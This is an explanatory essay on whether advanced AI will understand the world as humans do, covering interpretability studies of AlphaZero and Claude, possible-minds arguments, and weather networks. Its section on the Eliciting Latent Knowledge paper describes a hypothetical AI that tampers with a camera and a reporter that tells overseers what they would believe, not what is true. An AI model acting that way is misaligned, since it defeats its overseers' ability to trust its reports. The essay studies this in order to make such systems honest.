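# Will advanced AI understand the world as humans do, or in an alien way?

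## Three pictures of how an advanced AI might understand the world

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, hold conversations and prove theorems. Researchers disagree about what sort of understanding these systems have, and what sort stronger future systems will have. Some expect future systems to understand much that people do not, and to think in concepts people would not recognise. Others expect them to be more like a very good human expert, or an average one who works fast and costs almost nothing.

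"Understanding" here means having internal models that support correct prediction, explanation and action in some part of the world. A plumber understands a heating system in this sense if she can predict which radiator will go cold when a valve sticks, explain why, and fix it. The definition leaves open whether a machine that can do the same has any experience of doing so, and what the machine wants.

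The dispute took its present form in June 2022, when Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* responded to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, described three pictures. In the alien picture, which he attributed to Yudkowsky, advanced systems are very unlike people and understand many things that people do not. In the similar picture, they understand roughly what people understand, slightly better. In the cheap picture, they understand less than people do but make up for it with other advantages, such as speed and low cost.

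The alien picture claims both that an advanced AI would understand more than people do and that it would understand the world in a different way. Either claim can be true without the other. A physicist from the year 2200 would know much that nobody knows today but would still think like a person, while a bat perceives a dark cave in a way no human can but understands very little. Which picture fits can also vary between domains and change over time. One system might fit the alien picture in chess and the cheap picture in the laboratory, and its successor might fit neither.

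### Level and profile: an invented example

Two systems can be equally capable on average but have little else in common. Suppose an examiner tests a human expert and three AI systems, called Near, Spiky and Cheap, in five domains and marks each test out of 100. The scores are made up.

| | Human expert | Near | Spiky | Cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70 | 76 | 100 | 60 |
| Programming | 70 | 75 | 98 | 60 |
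| Reading a visual scene | 90 | 95 | 45 | 78 |
| Predicting how people will react | 80 | 85 | 60 | 68 |
| Designing biology experiments | 65 | 69 | 97 | 54 |
| Average | 75 | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Cost of one attempt at a task | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

Near and Spiky both average 80. Subtracting each one's average from its five scores gives its ability profile, or its pattern of strengths and weaknesses. In table order, the human expert's profile is −5, −5, +15, +5, −10. Near's is almost the same, at −4, −5, +15, +5, −11. Spiky's is +20, +18, −35, −20, +17, which differs from the human profile by an average of 30 points per domain. An employer who looked only at the averages would treat Near and Spiky as interchangeable and would not foresee Spiky's trouble interpreting a photograph of a laboratory bench.

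Cheap has a human profile at a lower level, though a real weak system could just as well be spiky. Cheap can make a hundred attempts for the price of one by the expert. On a problem that the expert solves half the time, Cheap might succeed 3% of the time. If Cheap's attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

That figure depends on some generous assumptions. Someone must be able to pick the right answer out of many wrong ones. The attempts must be independent, but copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes. Cheap must also have some chance of success on each attempt, because if the problem needs an idea that Cheap cannot form, even a million attempts will fail.

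### How developers build current systems

Today's leading systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, describes them in some detail. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In a network that processes images, early layers might respond to edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

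No programmer writes those features in. The network makes a guess, and a procedure called gradient descent calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, then adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. After billions or trillions of examples the network performs well, but nobody has written down how.

Developers of language models start with predictive pretraining, in which the network goes through a vast body of mostly human writing and predicts the next piece of text at each point. The feedback loop, meaning the path from a prediction to a signal of how good it was, is very short because the text already contains the correct next piece. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

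Reinforcement learning usually follows. The system attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards whatever scored well. The score may come from people's preferences between answers. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. In that case, the system may be scored only at the end of a long attempt.

Many recent systems also write a chain of thought, which is text they produce for themselves before answering. The safety report illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system that responded at once answered "a sugar cube" and gave reasons to fit. A reasoning system listed several candidates, including a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and chose the coffee bean.

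These methods differ in how likely they are to produce an alien mind. Human writing is full of human concepts, and learning those concepts helps a network predict it. Reinforcement learning favours whatever works, including strategies that no person has ever used.

### Three senses of "alien"

A system can be alien in its concepts, its pattern of abilities or its way of reasoning, and it can be alien in one of these but ordinary in another.

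Chess provides an example of alien concepts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's network for concepts that human chess lacks. They looked for patterns of internal activity that separate the lines of play AlphaZero prefers from those it rejects. They kept a pattern only if it helped another AI program play better and carried information missing from human games.

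In one of the researchers' positions, most players would capture with a rook and press the attack on a weakened king. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. The researchers showed positions like this to four leading grandmasters, who afterwards found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. The sample is small, but the result suggests that humans can learn concepts foreign to human chess. In outline, AlphaZero chooses a move as any club player does, by looking ahead through moves and replies.

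Arithmetic shows the reverse, with a model reaching a familiar answer by an unfamiliar method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the internal steps by which the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum while a parallel path determines the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Yet when a user asks how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

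*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found a method of this general kind in three other models. Each number has a position on a helix, which combines a place along a line with a position on one or more circles. A circle can work like a clock face with ten marks, spaced 36 degrees apart. To add 36 and 59, 36 points to mark 6, at 216 degrees, and 59 points to mark 9, at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is mark 5, the last digit of 95. A network can do this without measuring any angle, because the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b and the corresponding identity for sines give the position of the sum directly from the positions of the two numbers.

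This is perhaps less strange than it looks because, as the researchers point out, ordinary decimal digits are also a helix of this sort, with circles of 10, 100 and so on. Strange arithmetic also doesn't imply strange concepts. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time.

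The starkest examples of an alien ability profile date from November 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had worked on with Claude. Many mathematicians had considered the 167-year-old conjecture the most important open problem in their field. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs.

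In the same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reported how leading models did on elementary tasks. Given four tries, the top models solved at least 99.3% of the groups of related questions at least once, but no model solved more than 92.4% of them on every try. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The visual questions that were harder for humans tended to be easier for the models, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two orders of difficulty, where −1 would mean an exact reversal. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses.

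No top human mathematician has trouble seeing what is in a simple picture. Still, these results show that the top models lack reliability more than ability, since they could nearly always find the right answer in at least one attempt.

The Riemann proof is harder to place on the other two scales. Its conclusion is a statement in human mathematics, and mathematicians knew exactly what it meant long before anyone could prove it. But according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a version of the argument for human readers ran past 250,000 pages and was unreadable. Either foreign ideas or a huge number of familiar ones in no sensible order could produce such a text, and its length alone does not show which did.

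### Why the answer matters

Suppose developers build a system that can do almost any task at least as well as a person competent at it. Its mind may work much like a human mind, or very differently. According to an argument known as the anthropomorphic dilemma, both possibilities would cause problems.

If the system is human-like, developers can enlarge and copy whatever makes people capable. A useful habit of thought that took one scientist decades to acquire could pass to ten thousand copies in an afternoon. A larger memory would let the system connect more ideas. A mind that does not age could also learn directly from projects that outlast a human career, whereas people depend on what their predecessors wrote down. The system's abilities might then grow much faster than governments, or anyone else, could adjust.

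If the system is unlike a human, people can't understand it the way they understand one another. Someone who sees a neighbour leave the house with an umbrella knows why, because they both use umbrellas for the same reason. If the system shares little of this background, an observer can only extrapolate from its behaviour, and such extrapolations tend to fail when circumstances change. The system is also difficult to direct if nobody can follow its thoughts.

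But an AI can resemble humans to different degrees and in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku shares the concept of smallness with its users but adds numbers differently. Such an AI might bring some of each problem, or much of both, because fast growth does not depend on human-likeness alone. Any program is easy to copy, including one that nobody can read. Human-likeness strengthens the case for fast growth only if more thinking of the human kind keeps producing better results as developers add computing power, and that is an assumption.

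One can also doubt that an AI unlike humans would be hard to direct. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith accepts that advanced systems may well have strange motives but denies that disaster follows. Carlsmith compares them to image classifiers, which are reliable enough for practical use, even on unfamiliar images, although a doctored picture that would fool no person can fool them. By the same reasoning, an AI system has to behave safely in the dangerous situations it meets, but it need not match human judgement everywhere.

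The comparison is limited because a misclassified photograph usually does little harm and an image classifier does not make plans. Carlsmith grants that strangeness makes behaviour harder to predict, and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives.

People who cannot follow an AI's thinking can still inspect its workings or check its output. The work on AlphaZero and on Claude's arithmetic shows that researchers can recover some of what happens inside a network, though Anthropic estimated in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort. Mathematicians can trust the Riemann proof without following it, because the programs that check it do not depend on how its author thinks. No such checker exists for an economic policy or a military plan.

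The dilemma doesn't apply to the cheap picture, because the argument concerns systems that match competent people at nearly everything, and Cheap trails the expert in all five domains in the table above. Christiano thought AI systems would probably transform the world through speed and low cost well before they needed superhuman understanding of much of it. If so, people will have to deal with the consequences of AI while the systems causing them are still worse than humans at many things.

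## Before 2020: possible minds, and programs that learned games without human examples

People argued about how strange another mind could be long before anyone could build one to find out. In 1984 the British philosopher Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", and others took up the phrase. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan explains in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) that this space includes the minds that evolved on Earth, those that could have evolved here or elsewhere, and every sort of AI that someone might build.

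Sloman thought it was a mistake to divide things into those with minds and those without. According to Yampolskiy's survey *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman expected the space of possible minds to have many gaps rather than form a smooth scale. He wanted researchers to catalogue what different minds can do and work out what kinds of program would explain the differences.

Yudkowsky later described the space of possible minds as a map on which a tiny circle in one corner contains all humans, a slightly larger one contains all life on Earth, and the rest is minds in general. Yampolskiy offers a proof that the number of possible minds is infinite: take a mind with a favourite number, copy it, and raise the copy's favourite number by one. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that minds can understand the world differently, since two minds that differ only in their favourite number understand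 it identically. Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has a finite number of states, so some possible minds have far too many states for any human to understand them fully. That is probably true, but people seldom need full understanding, just as a doctor can diagnose measles without tracking every cell in the patient.

The map shows that many strange minds are possible, but not which minds developers are likely to build. Similarly, builders make houses even though almost every possible arrangement of a thousand bricks is a heap.

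### Why other minds seem human

Yudkowsky's *Humans in Funny Suits* (2008) argues against the feeling that any intelligent being must think roughly as people do. The title refers to aliens in film and television, who tend to look like actors in costume. Yudkowsky is more concerned with how they think than how they look, and he counts even a creature of pure crystal as a human in a funny suit if she thinks like a modern English speaker.

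The essay attributes this mistake to how people predict one another. A human brain is far too complicated to predict by working through its parts, so people use their own brains as models of other people's. They imagine having the other person's anger and beliefs, and notice what they would then do. Yudkowsky calls this empathic inference. It works because humans share the same basic mental machinery. Human ancestors never had to predict in detail a mind that lacked it.

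The method still produces an answer when someone applies it to a different kind of mind, but the answer reflects the person doing the imagining. Yudkowsky's example of something that works differently is natural selection, which builds complex machines but has no emotions. For much of the time since the 1960s, biologists have tried to stop one another from thinking of evolution as if it were a person.

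If this is right, the feeling that an AI must resemble its makers is not evidence either way about whether it will. One reader replied to the essay that a general warning against assuming aliens are like you is weak advice, and that knowing which features people are likely to get wrong would help more. Most of the essay's examples concern emotion. Yudkowsky imagines an alien with no sense of humour watching the Marx Brothers, completely baffled, but such an alien might still count, measure and predict eclipses much as people do.

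### Minsky's case for familiar minds

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had already argued that aliens would share ideas of that kind. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he predicted that people could converse with intelligent aliens who were willing to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. He based this prediction on two principles he called economics and sparseness.

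The economics principle starts from the fact that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and so has to manage them. Managing space and materials requires some idea of a thing, managing time requires some idea of a goal, and controlling what happens requires a way to represent causes. Minsky supports the claim about things with a calculation. A scene with 50 features has 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of them, or about a quadrillion. A mind that remembered only whole scenes would hardly ever meet the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. If it divided scenes into objects, it could recognise a chair in a room it had never entered.

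The sparseness principle concerns how minds find ideas. Evolution and thought both search through possible processes, and they must mostly try simple ones first. Few simple processes exist, and fewer still do anything useful, so separate searches will come across the same ones. An idea similar but not identical to one of these will be much more complicated, so a search will reach it much later, if at all.

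Minsky had some evidence for this. He and his student Daniel Bobrow had set out to run every possible Turing machine, starting with the simplest. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that follows a short table of rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one.

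He also tried to change arithmetic slightly and found he couldn't. Suppose someone leaves out the number 4 and declares that 2 + 2 = 5. Then 5 has to be even, as do 7 and 9, and once everything is consistent, the numbers have new names but their old properties. Or suppose that 139 and 145 are the same number. Then 6 equals zero and 4 + 5 equals 3, which makes the system useless for keeping track of real objects.

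Minsky called his arguments "very weak". One gap is that counting was the simplest useful behaviour among Turing machines, but other machinery might make other things simple. He accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things allow all kinds of variation. He also accepted that both principles might apply only to the early stages of a mind's development. On his account, an alien would share people's arithmetic and probably enough basic economics to discuss a trade, but its more complicated ideas could be quite different.

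The language models in the previous section, which add numbers by moving around circles, only partly fit this account. They arrive at ordinary arithmetic, as Minsky would expect. But on a clock face with ten marks, 3 and 13 are the same number, and Minsky dismissed number systems like that. The model that Anthropic studied makes such a system useful by combining it with a rough estimate of size. These models had also read a great deal of human arithmetic, so they did not discover it independently. A fair test of Minsky's argument needs a system that learned without human examples.

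### A crow designed for science

Minsky warned that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy only because people do not notice the complex machinery that does it for them. Christiano made the reverse point in a 2018 interview, that a task can feel hard but require little computation. Good chess players seem to draw on all their intelligence, yet a program designed for chess can play much better than any human while using far less computation than an insect's brain does.

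Christiano then asked whether science might be similar. He thought science clearly makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that it was unclear how much better. He found it conceivable, though he did not predict it, that a mind only as smart as a crow might far outcompete humans at science and engineering if it were designed for them.

Such a mind would have an extremely alien mix of abilities. It would fit awkwardly into the three pictures Christiano later described, because it would understand less than a person about most things but do better research.

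The argument is most open to doubt in its step from chess to science. A chess program can ignore everything outside the board, but a biologist investigating a failed experiment may have to consider the chemistry, the equipment, and whether somebody left the freezer open. If research often depends on such broad knowledge, a designer cannot save much by leaving it out. Chess shows that human brains can be very inefficient at a task they did not evolve for, but it does not show how inefficient they are at science.

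### How AlphaZero learned chess

Games provided the test that Minsky's argument needed, though not at first. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and turned out to be exceptionally strong. Schut and colleagues treat the move as a prominent example of knowledge that a machine had and people lacked. AlphaGo showed that a program that starts from human examples can go beyond them, but it could not show which concepts a program would form if it had never seen a human play.

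AlphaZero learned without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, describes how it trains. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of how the game will end. At the start the network's weights are random, so both outputs are useless. A search procedure then uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, spending more effort on the promising ones. In the version McGrath and colleagues trained, the search ran 800 simulations before each move.

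Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network does alone. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's move probabilities towards those produced by the search, and its estimate of the outcome towards the actual result of the game. The improved network makes the next search better, which gives the network better moves to learn from. McGrath and colleagues repeated the adjustment a million times, using 4,096 positions each time.

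People still gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and a search procedure. It can therefore show which ideas about chess a program finds when nobody teaches it any, but not whether a mind would invent planning for itself, as Minsky expected any intelligent alien to do.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in the network. They took some from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores positions using rules its programmers wrote, and added 116 more. The concepts range from simple ones, such as whether a player still has both bishops, to ones that require judgement, such as how safe a king is.

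For each concept, the researchers fitted a "probe", a formula that takes the activity of a limited number of the network's units, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and then checked on 30,000 others how well each one predicted its concept. For concepts with a numerical score, they measured success as

r² = 1 − (the probe's total squared error) ÷ (the total squared error from always guessing the average).

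A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. If a probe does well on the trained network but badly on the raw board and on an untrained network, training must have made the concept easier to read from the network.

Many of the probes followed that pattern. In the 2021 preprint of the same study, by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, r² for Stockfish's overall score of a position exceeded 0.75 by the tenth of the network's 20 main layers after 64,000 training steps. Many concepts were barely detectable until about step 32,000, 3% of the way through training, and then quickly became easier to detect. Early in training, the network's evaluation depended mainly on material, meaning which pieces each side has left. King safety and the mobility of the pieces became important later. Human beginners also tend to learn early that a queen is worth more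 than a pawn.

When the researchers retrained AlphaZero from a different random start, its concepts developed in much the same way, as the sparseness principle predicts, although both runs used the same network design and training method. AlphaZero's play developed differently from human chess, however. It began with different openings from those people first favoured and played a wider variety of moves.

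The match with human concepts was also incomplete. The probes never found a few of the concepts, and did especially badly with some about pawns. For threats and material, the match with Stockfish's scores improved at first, then declined in the later layers as AlphaZero grew stronger. The network may have begun to evaluate these things differently, used the information early and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

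In 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong, it rated White too highly, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore such a capture because its search will find it, while AlphaZero's network seems to look a move ahead by itself, which explains the errors. Both programs account for queen captures, but at different stages of their reasoning.

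These results show that the network contains information about human concepts, but not that it uses this information to choose moves. A more basic limitation is that probes can find only concepts that somebody has thought to look for.

### Concepts missing from human games

Schut and colleagues instead extracted patterns from AlphaZero without deciding beforehand what the patterns should mean. Their longer preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), details how they selected concepts and how well the grandmasters learned them.

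The researchers first tested whether AlphaZero's games contained anything that human games lacked. They fed the network 17,184 positions from each and counted the independent dimensions needed to represent each set. The raw board positions were almost equally varied, with 728 dimensions for AlphaZero and 730 for humans. In the last layer of the network's main body, AlphaZero's positions required 8,269 dimensions and the human positions required 7,857, or 95% as many. Dimensions are only a rough stand-in for concepts, but the comparison suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack, and that this extra part is fairly small.

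To find difficult ideas, Schut and colleagues used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, preferred different moves. They then tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier version of the network by having it study example positions along with AlphaZero's choices, and checked whether it could find AlphaZero's move in new examples. It learned much less from random positions taken from AlphaZero's games. The teaching test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and a novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, which would leave 17 or 18 of every thousand.

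The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved a set of puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's analysis, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers published anonymous percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

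| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

All four grandmasters improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. Together they still missed more than half of the puzzles after studying. The later puzzles may have been easier or harder than the earlier ones. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions, so some of the gain could come from practice with this kind of puzzle. In their comments, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose something else. The researchers suspect that the players fell back on old habits.

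One player's score rose from zero to two out of four on a concept that combines improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one of the practice positions, the player moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then moved the bishop to the same square. The advanced pawn left Black's king weaker, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Strong players already know about provoking pawns and sacrificing queens. The combination seems to be new, as does the willingness to give up a queen for a long-term advantage without an immediate attack.

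The teaching did not convey another concept, which involves playing for space instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle beforehand but missed its move in another afterwards.

Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it treats an idea as relevant. Human players learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, which steer them away from some plans. AlphaZero has no such rules, and it gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces. Its task is also different. A tired human playing another human may sensibly choose a simple path to victory or set a trap, while AlphaZero trained against an opponent as strong as itself and had no reason to win quickly.

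The study cannot establish how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans are unable to learn. The researchers searched only for concepts that a simple weighted sum of the network's activity could capture, so they would have missed more complex ones. They then kept only the concepts that another network could learn. The rejected candidates do not show how much humans cannot learn, because many of them may have been familiar ideas or quirks of a single position.

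AlphaZero taught itself chess and came to share many human concepts, along with some new ones that experts could partly learn. But chess is unusually favourable to this, because its rules are exact and both players can see the whole board. AlphaZero could also simulate any line of play accurately, and it always learned the outcome of each game. A chemist has to discover the rules by experiment, using instruments that may be faulty, and can wait months for an inconclusive result. Concepts that work in chess may not work in chemistry, so a program that learned chemistry without human examples might share more concepts with people than AlphaZero does, or far fewer.

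## 2021: could training produce knowledge that human science would not reach?

AlphaZero could learn chess by playing it, but a network that predicts hurricanes or burglaries has to learn from records of past ones, because nobody can replay them. People study the same events by proposing explanations and testing them, and the two methods may lead to different knowledge.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu tried to solve the safety problem of making an AI system tell people what it knows. They wrote the paper for the Alignment Research Center, a research group Christiano had founded. "Latent knowledge" is what a network's internal state encodes about the world but its output does not report. The problem would be minor if people could always discover the same facts themselves, so the paper has to explain why they might not. That explanation is an argument for part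 of the alien picture.

### The diamond and the camera

The paper describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owners to operate, so an AI system operates it for them. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video would look best to a person.

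The owners can judge only the video. A plan too complicated for them to follow might replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The predictor's internal state must reflect the tampering somehow, or the predictor could not have predicted the footage correctly. So the owners add a reporter, a second output that reads this internal state and answers questions about it. They train the reporter on simple cases where people can be sure what happened.

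Two very different reporters could come out of this training. A direct translator converts what the predictor knows into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" as follows:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
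| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief tampers with the camera, then takes the diamond | Diamond | No | Yes |

The owners can't train on cases like the one in the bottom row, because they would mislabel those cases. The two reporters get the same score on everything else, so gradient descent doesn't favor the translator. If the owners sometimes mislabel other cases too, the simulator scores better, because it copies their mistakes.

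To make the difference precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the owners each use a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows running from each variable to the ones that depend on it. The predictor starts with the footage so far and the planned actions, then calculates the probability of each value of every other variable, including the rest of the video. The owners reason in the same way with different variables. They might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator then has to search those points for the diamond and report which of the owners' categories its position falls into.

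Penalising complicated reporters favours the translator only while it is simpler than the simulator. The translator needs a mapping between the predictor's variables and human ones, while the simulator needs a model of how people reason. The model of human reasoning has a fixed size, but the mapping grows as the predictor's variables become more numerous or more remote from human ones. For example, the mapping is longer if the predictor represents the world as atoms than if it represents it as solid objects. Beyond some point the simulator is simpler, and the penalty favours it instead. Alien concepts therefore make honest answers harder to get, even to ordinary questions such as where a diamond is.

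In early 2022 the group offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals, which the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorts into families. One winning proposal imagines a thief who raises a fake screen in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. A translator's answers would hardly change between the ninth and tenth attempts, while a simulator's would switch from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise such jumps. The group replied that the predictor might store its knowledge in something like sentences, where adding "not" barely changes the text but reverses its meaning, so an honest translator's answers would jump too.

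### Gradient descent against science

Another approach is to improve the people. If the owners understood everything the predictor does, a reporter that simulated them would give true answers.

Christiano and colleagues first suppose that a person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels what really happened. Say the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. A reporter that copied the observers would now lose points. But a better simulator could check all hundred flaws and match the operator's labels perfectly. It would still miss an attack based on something nobody knows, such as a property of transistors that corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

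So people have to learn new things, and AI assistants could help. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their picture of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. They assume that the assistants do science competently and describe their results honestly. In their counterexample, even this help may not be enough.

Gradient descent selected the predictor's model because it fitted the data. Science improves the human model through changes that people understand at each step. Either process could take less effort to acquire a given piece of knowledge. Some of what the predictor knows may therefore be easy to learn by gradient descent but very hard for people to discover and explain.

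Suppose, for illustration, that training the predictor takes 100 units of computing, and that assistants able to find and explain everything it has learned would take 1,000. Christiano and colleagues want a method that uses only slightly more computing than the predictor alone, such as 110 units, because otherwise a competitor could skip the explanations and get the same performance with less. The extra 10 units allow some science, but not enough to explain everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people this much computing can produce will pass every test they can devise. If the vault's system later tampers with the camera by a method they do not know about, the reporter will say that the diamond is safe.

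The paper's example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A stronger version that only predicted shapes might cost far less to train than one that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The best way to predict a cell's behaviour could then be to train a large network, with nobody understanding much about it except that its predictions are usually right.

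The argument assumes only that training a predictor takes fewer resources than doing the science, and that competition makes this difference matter. It doesn't assume that humans are stupid or that some facts are beyond their understanding. AI assistance does not necessarily close the gap, because the same computing power that speeds up science can also train a bigger predictor.

But human science can also reach knowledge that gradient descent would not. In the 1840s, astronomers worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet must exist, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune about one degree from its calculated position. The astronomers had little data, but Newton's law of gravity let them reason about a planet nobody had identified. Gradient descent is best suited to the opposite situation, with a great many examples and no theory. Christiano and colleagues also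 concede in a footnote that somebody might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, though they do not see how such an argument would go.

### Concepts that do not line up

If gradient descent works better than human science, people could adopt its results. The paper considers a speculative method called imitative generalization, which searches for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. People would then benefit from gradient descent and still have a model they could use.

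This works if the improved model adds to the old one, for example by describing transistors better while keeping the same concepts of diamonds and robbers. In the worst case, the best model has no variables for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the video very accurately and still not know how to tell whether the diamond was gone. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of concepts a mind uses to represent the world.

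They do not regard the mismatch as hopeless. They compare it to receiving the program that runs our universe as a simulation. Working out its rules by science might have taken tens of thousands of years. Researchers who had the program and could watch it produce people walking and talking might need only a few years to find out which parts correspond to familiar things. Understanding an existing model can be much easier than discovering it, so people may be able to learn a model they would not have found themselves.

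An AI's concepts could differ from ours in several ways. It might predict how societies behave without referring to what any individual wants. It might reason about atoms where people reason about objects, though Christiano and colleagues think a deep disagreement about physics is unlikely. They worry most about a "messy" mismatch, in which the system relies on a tangle of correlations that no person would recognise as concepts. In the language models of 2021, they saw some structures they could recognise and many they could not, and they thought the models might do some of their thinking in quite alien ways.

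The paper proceeds as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a breaker, who tries to describe a case in which it fails. The breaker's case has to be possible, but it doesn't have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because a method that works on human-level systems might soon fail on more capable ones, with too little time to find another. The claim that gradient descent produces knowledge human science would not reach is one of the breaker's moves, not a forecast. They wrote that stories in which AI thinks in familiar ways may lack imagination, but that they found those stories plausible too.

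### What a hurricane model knows

Weather forecasting allows a partial test, because networks trained on past weather now compete with models built on explicit physics. Conventional models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move through it. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a network that instead learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. It takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the next one, and repeats this to forecast up to 15 days ahead. One forecast takes less than a minute on a specialised chip, so forecasters can look at a thousand possible futures for each storm.

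In tests on past storms, the network's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At the previous rate of improvement, that gain would have taken about ten years. The results appeared in *Nature* in August 2026.

The network has also done well on storms that happened after it was trained. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, gives its record in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6. The network predicted storms' paths better than any other publicly available model and better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, by as much as 30% at five days. It only matched the official forecasts of storms' strength, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases predicted strength best.

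Part of the gap in path forecasts arises because forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy for consistency. Officials cannot order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, the network had the smallest errors overall, but its predicted path swung back and forth. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, judged that the human forecasters had settled on the right track sooner.

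The network predicts hurricanes very well but does not explain them, so whether it understands them depends on whether one asks about prediction or explanation. Michigan Public (2025) reported that such models know nothing about physics, and quoted Franklin as saying that they find patterns "in very subtle ways that a person could not extract on their own". Nobody gave the network the equations, but it may have learned regularities that amount to some of the same physics, since a system that predicts moving air for days must track something about how air moves.

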